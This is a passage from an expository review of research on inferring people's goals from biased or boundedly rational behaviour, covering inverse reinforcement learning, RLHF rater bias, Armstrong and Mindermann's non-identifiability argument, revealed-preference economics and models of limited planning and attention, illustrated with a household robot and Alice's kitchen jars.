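Hong and colleagues tested their bound in three gridworlds. A simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more, and the observer had to infer how much more. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. Larger biases led to larger errors in the inferred reward, but small biases never led to very large errors.

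They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. In one condition, the simulated player was still learning the game. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most work on IRL assumes a person's policy stays the same. But someone who has just moved into a home may still be working out where things should go in the kitchen.

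For the final test, ten real people played the game, and Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. An observer who took them for skilled pilots could easily think they were aiming at a pad nearer the middle. Hong and colleagues gradually mixed the imitation policy into the observer's model of human behavior, and the error in the inferred pad position fell as the model came closer to how the players behaved.

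This is encouraging, but the mixing made the test easier. Each step moved the model directly toward the right answer, because the researchers already had the policy they were trying to match. Someone improving a model of household habits has no such policy and might fix one bias while leaving another that had partly offset it. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and measure error by the distance between weights. If the weights are all close to zero, two reward functions can have nearly the same weights and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

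The two papers are compatible, because one describes possible errors and the other reports the errors that occurred in experiments with a few plausible biases. For a household robot, the experiments are probably the better guide to small, gradual errors. They provide little evidence about people who follow fixed rules, since all the simulated people were trying to maximize something.

### When raters share a bias

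Chatbot developers face a related problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores responses. The usual formula treats the rater as a noisy optimizer and the scores as the values the rater is trying to maximize.

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce people's comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses, a, b, c and d. Raters choose b over d 98 percent of the time, d over c 94 percent of the time and c over b 64 percent of the time. These preferences form a circle, so no scores can match them. Fitting the noisy-optimizer formula to them gives c and d higher scores on average than a and b, although the average log-odds in the raters' own comparisons favor a and b. The case assumes unlimited data, so collecting more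 comparisons wouldn't correct the error.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, argue that using one β for every comparison treats systematic bias as if it were random noise. They had a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias had influenced a given choice, and set β separately for each comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

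Here t is the probability of bias at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. β is near 1 for a choice that looks unbiased and near 0 for one that looks biased. Horter and colleagues set β for each choice instead of each question, so a rater who avoids a common trap still counts fully.

They tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases, including 205 questions covering eight biases. In the training data, the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the adjusted β were significantly less likely than models trained without it to prefer biased answers.

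When there are three biased comparisons for every correct one between the same two answers, the fitted scores favor the correct answer only if the adjustment makes β for the biased choices less than a third of β for the correct ones. The language model can therefore make some mistakes, but it has to recognize most of the bias. Recognizing it was easier here than it would be in a kitchen, because the questions had right answers and the researchers generated the biased choices themselves.

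Lowering β also only limits the error. If a robot suspected that Alice was following the first-slot rule and set β to zero for her jars, it would return to 50 percent. That is the right answer for this rule, but a robot that set β to zero for every heuristic would discard whatever the others reveal about what people want.

### When irrational behavior reveals more

Some departures from optimal behavior make a person's goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several biases, including excessive optimism, shortsightedness and an illusion of control over chance events. They used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which made 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the person's exact bias watched up to 30 actions and updated its beliefs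 about the rewards by Bayes' rule.

With 30 actions, every bias except one led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses based on prospect theory. Optimism at a particular strength helped most. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength for each bias, which tilts the comparison somewhat in the biases' favor.

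Behavior is informative to the extent that it changes with what the person wants, and perfectly rational people with different wants often do the same thing. If Alice never made mistakes, she would put every jar in the near slot whether she preferred it by 1 or by 2. If she is a noisy optimizer with β = 2, she does so 88 percent of the time in the first case and 98 percent in the second, so an observer can infer how strongly she prefers the near slot from how often she errs. Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments an observer can learn everything about the reward from biased behavior but nothing from rational behavior.

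They found a clearer example in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into traffic and the observer had to choose among four possible reward functions. The driver planned a fixed number of steps ahead:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained over the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Guessing uniformly among the four reward functions would give a log loss of 1.386. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward function, so the observer learned almost nothing. The shortsighted drivers went off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, which made their preferences easier to infer.

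These gains depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat every biased person as a noisy optimizer with β = 10, its inferences were sometimes worse than the prior, as with the overconfident robot and the jars. In one gridworld, a person who could plan only a few steps ahead walked to a small nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for her to consider. The observer inferred that the nearby reward must be almost as large as the distant one.

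An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. An observer that knew the kind of bias but assumed the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed noisy optimization. So did an observer that confused two forms of shortsightedness, a short planning horizon and steep discounting. But the people were simulated, and each had a single bias that the researchers could write down exactly.

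A heuristic helps in the same way only if it responds to the person's goal. Alice's first-slot rule doesn't, so even a robot that knows the rule perfectly learns nothing about her preference from where she puts her jars. If she instead takes the first slot that is good enough, a jar in the near slot means only that the slot was good enough, while a jar in the far slot means that the near one wasn't.

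## Can a person's goal be separated from the heuristic that served it?

Usually nobody has told the robot which rule Alice follows when she puts away her jars, so it has to infer both the rule and her goal from the same evidence. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behavior alone can't determine both, even with unlimited data and a preference for simple explanations.

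### Any goal fits any behavior

Their argument starts from the idea that a policy π is the joint product of a reward function R and a human model p, which they call a planner:

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to find p and R, which is a little like having to name two numbers given only their product, 12. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every state, including states that never come up, so there is nothing more to learn by watching.

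Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is that one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Alice's habit of keeping to the walls is a planner of this kind, so her path round the vase is compatible with every reward function.

Researchers already knew that IRL can't pin down a reward function completely. Doubling every reward changes neither the best policy nor the ranking of outcomes, so that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer sees optimal behavior in enough different environments, but Armstrong and Mindermann's remains no matter how many the observer sees.

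The cautious robot described earlier could learn more about Alice's jars from a second kitchen because it considered only two human models, the noisy optimizer and the first-slot rule. If Alice switched slots in the new kitchen to use whichever she reached first, the robot would conclude that she was following the rule. A robot that allowed every planner would also have to consider that she might want each jar in the slot she reaches first, and be getting exactly what she wants.

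Such a robot also could not guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

### Three explanations that are too easy

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then give three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy and need hardly more program than the policy itself:

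| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the policy | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing, and puts her jars in near slots anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does, and always does what she hates most |

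In a short talk, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behavior are ones like "humans are fully rational", meaning that a person always wants whatever they are doing.

These degenerate pairs are simple because they can be built from any compatible pair. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into one of the pairs in the table. If the shortest program for any compatible pair has 1,000,000 bits and the extra lines take 100, a degenerate pair needs a program of at most 1,000,100 bits.

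Another rival to the true pair (p, R) is (−p, −R), where −p is a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. Both pairs fit Alice's behavior equally well, so her behavior can't show whether she is fairly good at getting what she wants or equally good at getting what she doesn't want.

Opposite goals can also explain the same action even when the person plans in an ordinary way. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a strong hand at poker and calling Bob's bet. Calling makes sense if she wants the money and judges from the cards that she is probably ahead. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judges from his confident manner that he has the better hand.

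Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Even if running time counts as well as program length, "Alice wants nothing" is still a simple explanation, because a planner that ignores the reward function takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but an observer could still combine them, using one pair in some states and another in the rest.

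### Is the true pair really more complicated?

Complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating both. Ordinary programming languages should qualify, but defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

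The meaning of "about as simple" matters more. Armstrong and Mindermann treat two pairs as comparable if their lengths differ by at most a small constant, but the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit. A difference of 100 bits, as in the example above, would make the longer pair about 10³⁰ times less probable. If the true pair were the shortest of all, a simplicity prior could still favor it overwhelmingly over the pairs in the table.

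The argument therefore also needs the claim that the true pair is well above the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, and they label it a conjecture. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about which decisions are irrational. Such a pair would have to contain a lot of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments of rationality also differ between cultures and between people, and one person's judgments change with the order of the questions. People have looked for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

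These are good reasons to think that the true pair is complicated, but human behavior is complicated too. If people's brains contain something like goals and rules for pursuing them, the shortest program for their behavior might describe those goals and rules. A degenerate pair would then have to include the same description plus the extra lines. Physicists still use simplicity to find laws, even though someone could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that lists everything that happens. The conjecture is true only if the way humans classify biases contains information that can't be derived from behavior in a simple way. That is plausible, since two people can agree on everything Alice will do and still disagree about which of her habits are mistakes.

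Peer reviewers at NIPS, a machine learning conference, had similar doubts about an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). One called the key assumption about complexity strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. Another objected that the paper made strong claims about human behavior without any experiments on people.

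The sign-reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. A programmer can usually turn a maximizer into a minimizer by changing one symbol, and reversing the signs of the rewards needn't make the program longer. So even with a simplicity prior that favored the true pair, the robot would be unsure whether Alice likes near slots or dislikes them.

We reject the reversed pair only because we already assume that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about the reward function or the planner that no amount of observed behavior can establish. Treating people as noisy optimizers is a strong normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that much weaker ones would suffice, given enough data. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some normative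 assumptions.

Asking Alice what she wants doesn't avoid the need for such assumptions, because her answer is also behavior that the robot has to interpret. To use it as evidence, the robot has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants, which is reasonable when the question is about jars. An observer could also look inside the decision process. If it could read poker-playing Alice's algorithm, it might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human brain, the observer would first have to work out which activity represents the cards.

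### How much less a snapshot contains

A robot that sees only a room knows far less than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. Suppose Alice has ten shelves, each with a left slot and a right slot, and can approach each shelf from either side. A policy without randomness specifies a slot for each of the 20 combinations of shelf and side, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible policies. The robot finds a jar in the left slot of every shelf but doesn't know which side Alice approached each one from.

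For each shelf, this rules out only one of four possibilities, that she uses the right slot from both sides. The robot is left with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible policies, including always using the left slot and always using the first slot she reaches. Even an observer who knew her full policy wouldn't know what she wanted.

Beliefs add further uncertainty, even about someone who optimizes perfectly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. The system might have learned either of two models of the disease, which agree on everything observed so far. If the patients then also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, the first treatment works for 20 percent of them and the second for 80 percent under one model, while under the other the figures are 80 and 40 percent. An observer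 who knows that the system's goal is for patients to recover still can't predict which treatment it will choose.

### One set of choices, several procedures

Economists have worked on the easier problem of inferring preferences when they know, or assume, how a person chooses. The standard method, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, treats someone who chooses x when y is available as preferring x to y. It assumes that the person considered every option and ranks them all on a single scale.

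Manzini and Mariotti, in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, replace the single scale with two criteria applied in a fixed order. The first removes options to leave a shortlist, and the second picks from what remains. They give the example of a commuter with three routes to work, some of which are occasionally closed:

| Routes open | Route taken |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |
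| A, B and C | A |

No single ranking can produce these choices, because the first three form a circle. Such circles are common, appearing in 52 percent of choices in one four-option experiment that Manzini and Mariotti cite. But the commuter may be comparing routes first on traffic and then on length. B has less traffic than C, and the other pairs are hard to compare on traffic. C is shorter than A, and A is shorter than B. When all three are open, the commuter would rule out C because B has less traffic, then choose A over B because A is shorter.

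Manzini and Mariotti proved that two conditions are enough to test for this procedure. First, an option chosen from each of two menus must also be chosen when the menus are combined. Second, if someone picks steak when the only other dish is fish, and still picks steak when many pizzas are added, they must not pick fish when only a few of those pizzas are added. A commuter who took route B whenever only one other route was open, but took A when all three were open, would fail the first condition.

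Choices that pass the test don't completely reveal the criteria. The four choices in the table imply that B beats C on the first criterion and C beats A on the second. But A could beat B on either, and the choices don't show that the criteria are traffic and length.

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) explains the same pattern differently. In its model, a person has one ranking but doesn't notice every option. The commuter might like C best but overlook it whenever B is open. Or she might like A best and C least, but overlook A when the only alternative is C.

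If we assume nothing about what people notice, any preference could explain any choices, because people may have overlooked every option they didn't choose. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem. Masatlioglu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that removing an option someone hasn't noticed doesn't change what else she notices. This assumption holds for many simple rules, such as looking only at the first page of search results.

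Under this assumption, we can recover some of a person's preferences. If she chooses x, and removing y changes her choice, she must have noticed y and chosen x anyway, so she prefers x to y. Closing B changes the commuter's choice from A to C, so she prefers A to B. C could still be her favorite, her least favorite or in between.

Knowing that somebody used a heuristic is therefore not enough to infer their preferences if several heuristics fit their choices. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, show that many other models of choice are equivalent to special cases of limited attention. Masatlioglu and colleagues do give an example of shortlisting that limited attention can't explain. But choices alone will often be insufficient to determine which procedure a person used, and therefore what they prefer.

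### When knowing the procedure reverses the answer

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed making no assumptions about procedures. By their criterion, y is better for a person than x if she sometimes chooses y when x is available and never chooses x when y is. This cautious criterion often leaves options unranked. For the commuter, it ranks A above B and B above C but does not rank A against C.

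Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example in which it still gets the answer wrong. A shop sells four cereals in two aisles, each with room for two. Cornflakes and oats go in the first aisle whenever they are in stock. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too big to share an aisle. Granola goes in the first aisle only if there is still room after the others. One customer likes granola best, then muesli, oats and cornflakes, but visits only the first aisle.

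| In stock | First aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| Muesli, cornflakes | Cornflakes | Cornflakes |
| All four | Cornflakes, oats | Oats |
| Muesli, oats, granola | Muesli, oats | Muesli |
| Muesli, granola | Muesli, granola | Granola |

A shopper never buys muesli when cornflakes are in stock, because muesli is then always in the other aisle. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion therefore ranks cornflakes above muesli. An observer who assumes limited attention concludes the opposite. When cornflakes run out, she switches from oats to muesli, so she had noticed the cornflakes and preferred oats to them. When oats run out as well, she switches from muesli to granola, so she had noticed the oats and preferred muesli to them. She therefore prefers muesli to cornflakes.

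The observer needs to know only that removing something a person hasn't noticed doesn't change what she pays attention to, and doesn't need to know about the aisles. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if a person is known to believe she has fewer options than she does, an observer should take this into account, but finding out that she believes this is difficult.

Limited attention also has a serious weakness, because we can use it to infer preferences only when removing an option changes a choice. If a customer's choices are perfectly consistent, they reveal nothing about her preferences, because she may have compared everything or noticed only what she buys. Masatlioglu and Nakajima, in *Completing Incomplete Revealed Preference under Limited Attention*, suggest filling such gaps with the model-free approach wherever it doesn't contradict the preferences already revealed. Stronger assumptions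 about attention can also help. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, found that a stricter model revealed more about preferences while explaining experimental choices almost as well.

In 2012, Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant treated choices that vary with irrelevant circumstances as distortions of one underlying preference, and asked which preferences could have produced them through a given process, such as satisficing (taking the first option that is good enough). If Alice is satisficing and uses whichever slot she reaches first, both are good enough and her preference between them is unknown. If she passes the far slot first and still uses the near one, she must prefer the near one.

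All these methods compare choices from different sets of options. A finished kitchen shows where each jar ended up, but seldom which slots were free when Alice put it away. A robot would do better with several snapshots of the kitchen, especially from before and after a shelf filled up.

### Keeping every reward that fits

An observer can keep every reward function compatible with what it has seen, instead of choosing one. IRL researchers call this the feasible reward set. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, show how observing imperfect people can shrink this set. They assume the observer watches one perfect optimizer and several less skilled people who want the same thing, and knows the most reward each less skilled person could be losing.

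Suppose an expert always takes action 1, so its reward r₁ must be at least r₂, the reward for action 2. A less skilled person takes action 2, and the observer knows that this costs her at most 0.2. The difference must then be between 0 and 0.2:

0 ≤ r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.2

If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expert's behavior alone is consistent with half of all possible pairs of rewards. Adding the second person's behavior reduces this to 18 percent, because she acts differently from the expert and is known to do nearly as well.

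Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume an expert demonstrator. For each person, they find the reward functions under which that person loses no more than a stated amount, then keep only the functions that qualify for everyone. They tested this in a gridworld with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one. Under the inferred reward, the truly best policy fell short of the best possible score by 0.389 with one person and by 0.043 with 20. A method based on noisy optimization barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the reward to the detours most people took.

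These people made different mistakes, so together they covered all the shortcuts. In a family that has always used the first slot, each additional member would add no new information.

The method also needs limits on people's losses, which can't be inferred from behavior alone because working out what Alice loses by a choice requires knowing what she wants. Suppose each slot is worth between 0 and 1 to her, she always uses the near one, and the robot has good reason to think that she loses at most 0.3 per jar by doing so. She may prefer the near slot by any amount, or the far slot by up to 0.3. The robot still can't tell which she prefers, but it can infer that she loses at most 0.3 if it leaves a jar in the near slot and could lose as much as 1 if it moves the jar to the far one. If it had assumed that she loses nothing, it would have ruled out a preference for the far slot without evidence.

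When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs. This is feasible for a task with a score, but in a kitchen the robot would need Alice to tell it how well it was doing.

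## How can models of limited planning and attention be used to infer goals?

An observer can also narrow the possibilities by assuming that Alice plans how to get what she wants, but with particular limits. She may have false beliefs, give in to temptation, look only a few steps ahead or overlook part of the room. If the observer can simulate such a planner, it can work backward from her behavior to her goal, much as RLSP does with a noisy optimizer.

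### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modeled a person who may be wrong about the world and who discounts later rewards hyperbolically. A reward d steps away counts for only a fraction of its value:

1 / (1 + kd)

The constant k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k = 1, and Alice values a donut shop at 6 and a vegetarian café at 10. She passes the shop on her way to the café. When the shop is four steps away and the café six, the donuts count for 6/5 = 1.2 and the café for 10/7 = 1.4, so she heads for the café. When she is one step from the shop and three from the café, the donuts count for 6/2 = 3 and the café for 10/4 = 2.5, so she stops for donuts.

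A "naive" planner like Alice doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, whereas a "sophisticated" one does and takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. Evans and colleagues also put an identical shop closer to where Alice starts. An optimizer who wanted donuts would have gone there, and one who wanted the café would have gone all the way to the café. Alice did neither, so their algorithm infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

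The algorithm infers beliefs at the same time. Someone who reaches the café by the longer route may have been avoiding temptation or heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. A single walk is consistent with both explanations, so the algorithm assigns a probability to each.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 50 participants saw someone choose donuts twice and the café once, by the longer route. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Participants were close to evenly split, with 54 percent (plus or minus seven points) thinking the person preferred the café. In another experiment, participants wrote their own explanations of a single walk, and their three most common kinds of explanation were also the algorithm's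 top three. But as with the cookie crumbs, a match with observers' judgments is weak evidence of accuracy, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

### Plans that fail

Someone with accurate beliefs and plenty of patience can still fail because planning is hard. In Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, the simulated person considers possible future states until a randomly drawn budget runs out. She then carries out the partial plan she has found, and plans again when she reaches its end or something unexpected happens. Her search tends to explore states that look cheap:

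P(explore s next) ∝ exp(−(cost of reaching s + estimated distance from s to the goal) / γ)

Here γ sets how random the search is. The randomness affects which plan she finds, but she then follows that plan exactly.

One test used a maze with three gems behind locked doors and keys that each work once. In one run, a simulated person who wants the blue gem spends her first key on a door that brings her closer to it, without realizing that she needs to collect two other keys. As a result, she can no longer reach the gem. The observer still infers that she wanted it, because she walked past the door to the red gem and opened one that leads toward the blue gem.

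Eight people judged the goals behind ten such paths, six of them inefficient or failed. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm and at 0.51 with those of a method that assumed noisy optimization. When a path doubled back to fetch a missed key, the noisy-optimization method was slow to revise its estimate of the goal, because it could treat the backtracking as random noise.

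The algorithm also did fairly well on paths made by five people. Three quarters of the way through a path, it ranked the right goal first 79 percent of the time in the gem maze, which had three possible goals, and 73 percent of the time in a word-building game with five. Results on simulated paths were more mixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave one version of the noisy-optimizer method the observed paths in advance, so that it could concentrate its computation on them. Three quarters of the way through, that version ranked the right goal first more often than their algorithm did in all four settings, although it gave the right goal less probability in three of them. So part of the benefit of modeling a limited planner was computational, because the observer only has to extend a few partial plans instead of working out the best way to reach every goal.

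### How hard was the better option to find?

In the noisy-optimizer formula, the chance of a mistake depends on how much better one action is than another, but not on how hard it is to work out which is better. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone in a maze who chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. In a second maze, the route to the orange star is just as long as before but harder to work out, and she goes to the blue star, whereas an optimizer would choose the same star in both mazes.

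A robot in a kitchen can use differences in difficulty to infer what Alice wants. Suppose she can put a jar straight into the far slot on one shelf, but would have to move two pans first on another. The robot finds a jar in the far slot on the first shelf and in the near slot on the second. If it models her as a noisy optimizer with β = 2 and ignores the small effort of moving pans, the evidence from the two jars cancels out and its belief stays at 50 percent.

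Now suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she plans one step ahead or three. A one-step planner never considers the far slot behind the pans, so she uses the near slot there whatever she prefers. The probability of finding both jars where they are is:

- 0.881 × (½ × 0.119 + ½ × 1) = 0.493 if she prefers far
- 0.119 × (½ × 0.881 + ½ × 1) = 0.112 if she prefers near

The robot's belief that she prefers far is now 0.493 / (0.493 + 0.112), or 81 percent. But this calculation requires knowing that the pans were in the way when she put the jar down, and they may have moved since.

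Jacob and colleagues treat the planning budget as unknown and average over its possible values, as in this example. Considering many budgets takes little extra computation if the person's planning resembles an "anytime" algorithm, which can stop at any moment and still give an answer. A search 20 steps deep produces the answers for every smaller depth along the way.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated people who searched mazes 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. It predicted 44 percent of their next moves, compared with 20 percent for a noisy-optimizer model. It recovered the five planning budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors entirely to mistakes about the rewards. Even in ideal conditions, it was harder to infer what people wanted than how far ahead they planned.

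With real people, the gains in prediction were small. In a game where players described colors to each other, the method identified the intended color 84.0 percent of the time when Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, compared with 83.9 percent for the noise-based model. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the noise-based model. In chess, it predicted 44.2 percent of moves, compared with 43.8 percent for the best existing kind of model. The inferred budgets made sense, since stronger chess players and players with more time appeared to search more. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win, so the chess experiment doesn't test whether the method can infer goals.

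A person may also plan further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function shared by several planners. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for anything later. A separate network decides how much weight each planner gets in each state. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a participant's next action in situations it had not trained on:

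| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| IRL with an unlimited planning horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Several planning depths, same weights throughout an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several planning depths, weights vary by state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing several planning depths improved predictions, and letting their weights vary by state improved them a little more. But direct imitation still predicted better, and the new human model changed the inferred goals much less than it changed the predictions. Kim and colleagues found that the rewards from their method and from ordinary IRL had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. Running the same method twice gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.87. Because these correlations only compare inferred rewards with each other,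 they can't show which method came closer to what participants wanted.

In the crossing task, the inferred reward favored moving forward over standing still in all ten kinds of situation that Kim and colleagues compared, although participants stood still more often in six of them. This difference is sensible, since people waiting for a gap in traffic presumably want to get across.

### Planning with a simplified picture

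Resource-rational models assume that people make the best use of limited computation, counting the cost of thinking. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, apply this idea to what people pay attention to. They propose that a person plans with a "construal", a simplified picture of the task that leaves some things out. The value of a construal c is:

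value(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

C(c) is the number of things in the picture. The plan π_c is the one that would be best if nothing else existed, and U(π_c) is how well it works in the real world. Someone whose picture of a living room includes the coffee table but not the couch may trip over the couch while carrying out a plan to pull the table aside.

In the vase example, going round the vase costs Alice one unit of reward. If noticing the vase also costs one unit, and she always uses the more valuable construal, she behaves as follows:

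| Cost to her of a broken vase | Value of a picture with the vase | Value of a picture without it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | Walks through it |
| 1.5 | −2 | −1.5 | Walks through it |
| 4 | −2 | −4 | Goes round it |

Alice goes around the vase only if breaking it would lower her utility by more than 2, whereas a perfect optimizer would do so if the loss were more than 1. A robot that finds the vase broken and assumes Alice optimizes perfectly will therefore conclude that her loss is at most 1, when it could be as high as 2.

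Ho and colleagues tested the theory on people finding their way through mazes. In the first experiment, 161 participants each completed 12 mazes with seven obstacles and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include in their mental picture of the maze. A later experiment used obstacles that were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it, and participants remembered these better than irrelevant ones. Another group followed a trail of crumbs along the same paths without having to plan. The theory still helped explain the planners' memory after Ho and colleagues accounted for this group's memory, so walking the route could not by itself explain the result. The theory also compared well with ten other explanations, including some based on how people might search through possible plans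 and others based on how the maze looked.

This is good evidence that people simplify a task before planning, and that what they leave out depends on their goal. How they find such a good simplification is less clear. Ho and colleagues computed the predictions by planning with every possible construal, which for seven obstacles means solving 2⁷ = 128 planning problems instead of one. Todd and Gigerenzer's objection to optimization under constraints seems to apply here, since choosing the best construal this way takes more work than planning with the full task. Ho and colleagues say the calculation is not meant to describe how people think. An observer could still use it to infer goals if people arrive at roughly the same construals by some easier method, such as experience with similar tasks.

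### Drivers who overlook ice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add habits of attention to this theory. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice everywhere, while someone from southern California may hardly notice it. The probability that a driver uses construal C is:

P(C) ∝ exp(value of C + λ_ice × ice patches in C + λ_cone × cones in C + λ_parked × parked cars in C)

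Each λ is a bias toward noticing one kind of object, or toward overlooking it if λ is negative. With λ_ice = −10, including an ice patch in the picture carries a penalty of 11 units, 10 for the bias and 1 for the effort. The driver will therefore tend to overlook the ice unless noticing it improves the plan by more than 11 units.

In a simple simulated world, a driver gets 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice has no penalty of its own, but it makes the car slip sideways 40 percent of the time. In one scene, a driver with λ_ice = −10 drives over one ice patch and avoids another. With λ_ice = −100, she drives over both and risks hitting parked cars.

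Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with biases about ice, cones and parked cars set at random between −50 and 50. They recorded 125 drives by each driver across 25 scenes and tried to recover the three biases from them. They estimated the ice and cone biases well, but the parked-car bias was much harder to recover. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even a driver with a strong bias toward overlooking parked cars will usually notice one in her way. Her bias then has little effect on her driving, so the drives contain little information about it.

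They also tested whether ordinary IRL could reproduce a driver who ignores ice by assuming she likes it. They gave IRL the true rewards and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, how noisy her choices were, and how much she discounted the future. The real driver had driven over two ice patches between cones about equally often. The best-fitting IRL driver mostly drove over the first, steered more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

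The bonus fails because it changes what the driver wants but not what she expects to happen. A driver who likes ice still plans for the chance of slipping, while one who hasn't noticed the ice plans as if the road were dry. Skalse and Abate's warning about errors in the dynamics applies here, because a model of the real, icy road doesn't match the dry road the second driver is planning for.

Banerjee and colleagues then used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They simulated 215 drivers with biases about how other vehicles were moving, and recovered the biases well from 12 minutes of driving per driver. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed a driver notices exactly one other vehicle. With 15 vehicles in a scene, this leaves 15 construals to evaluate instead of 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

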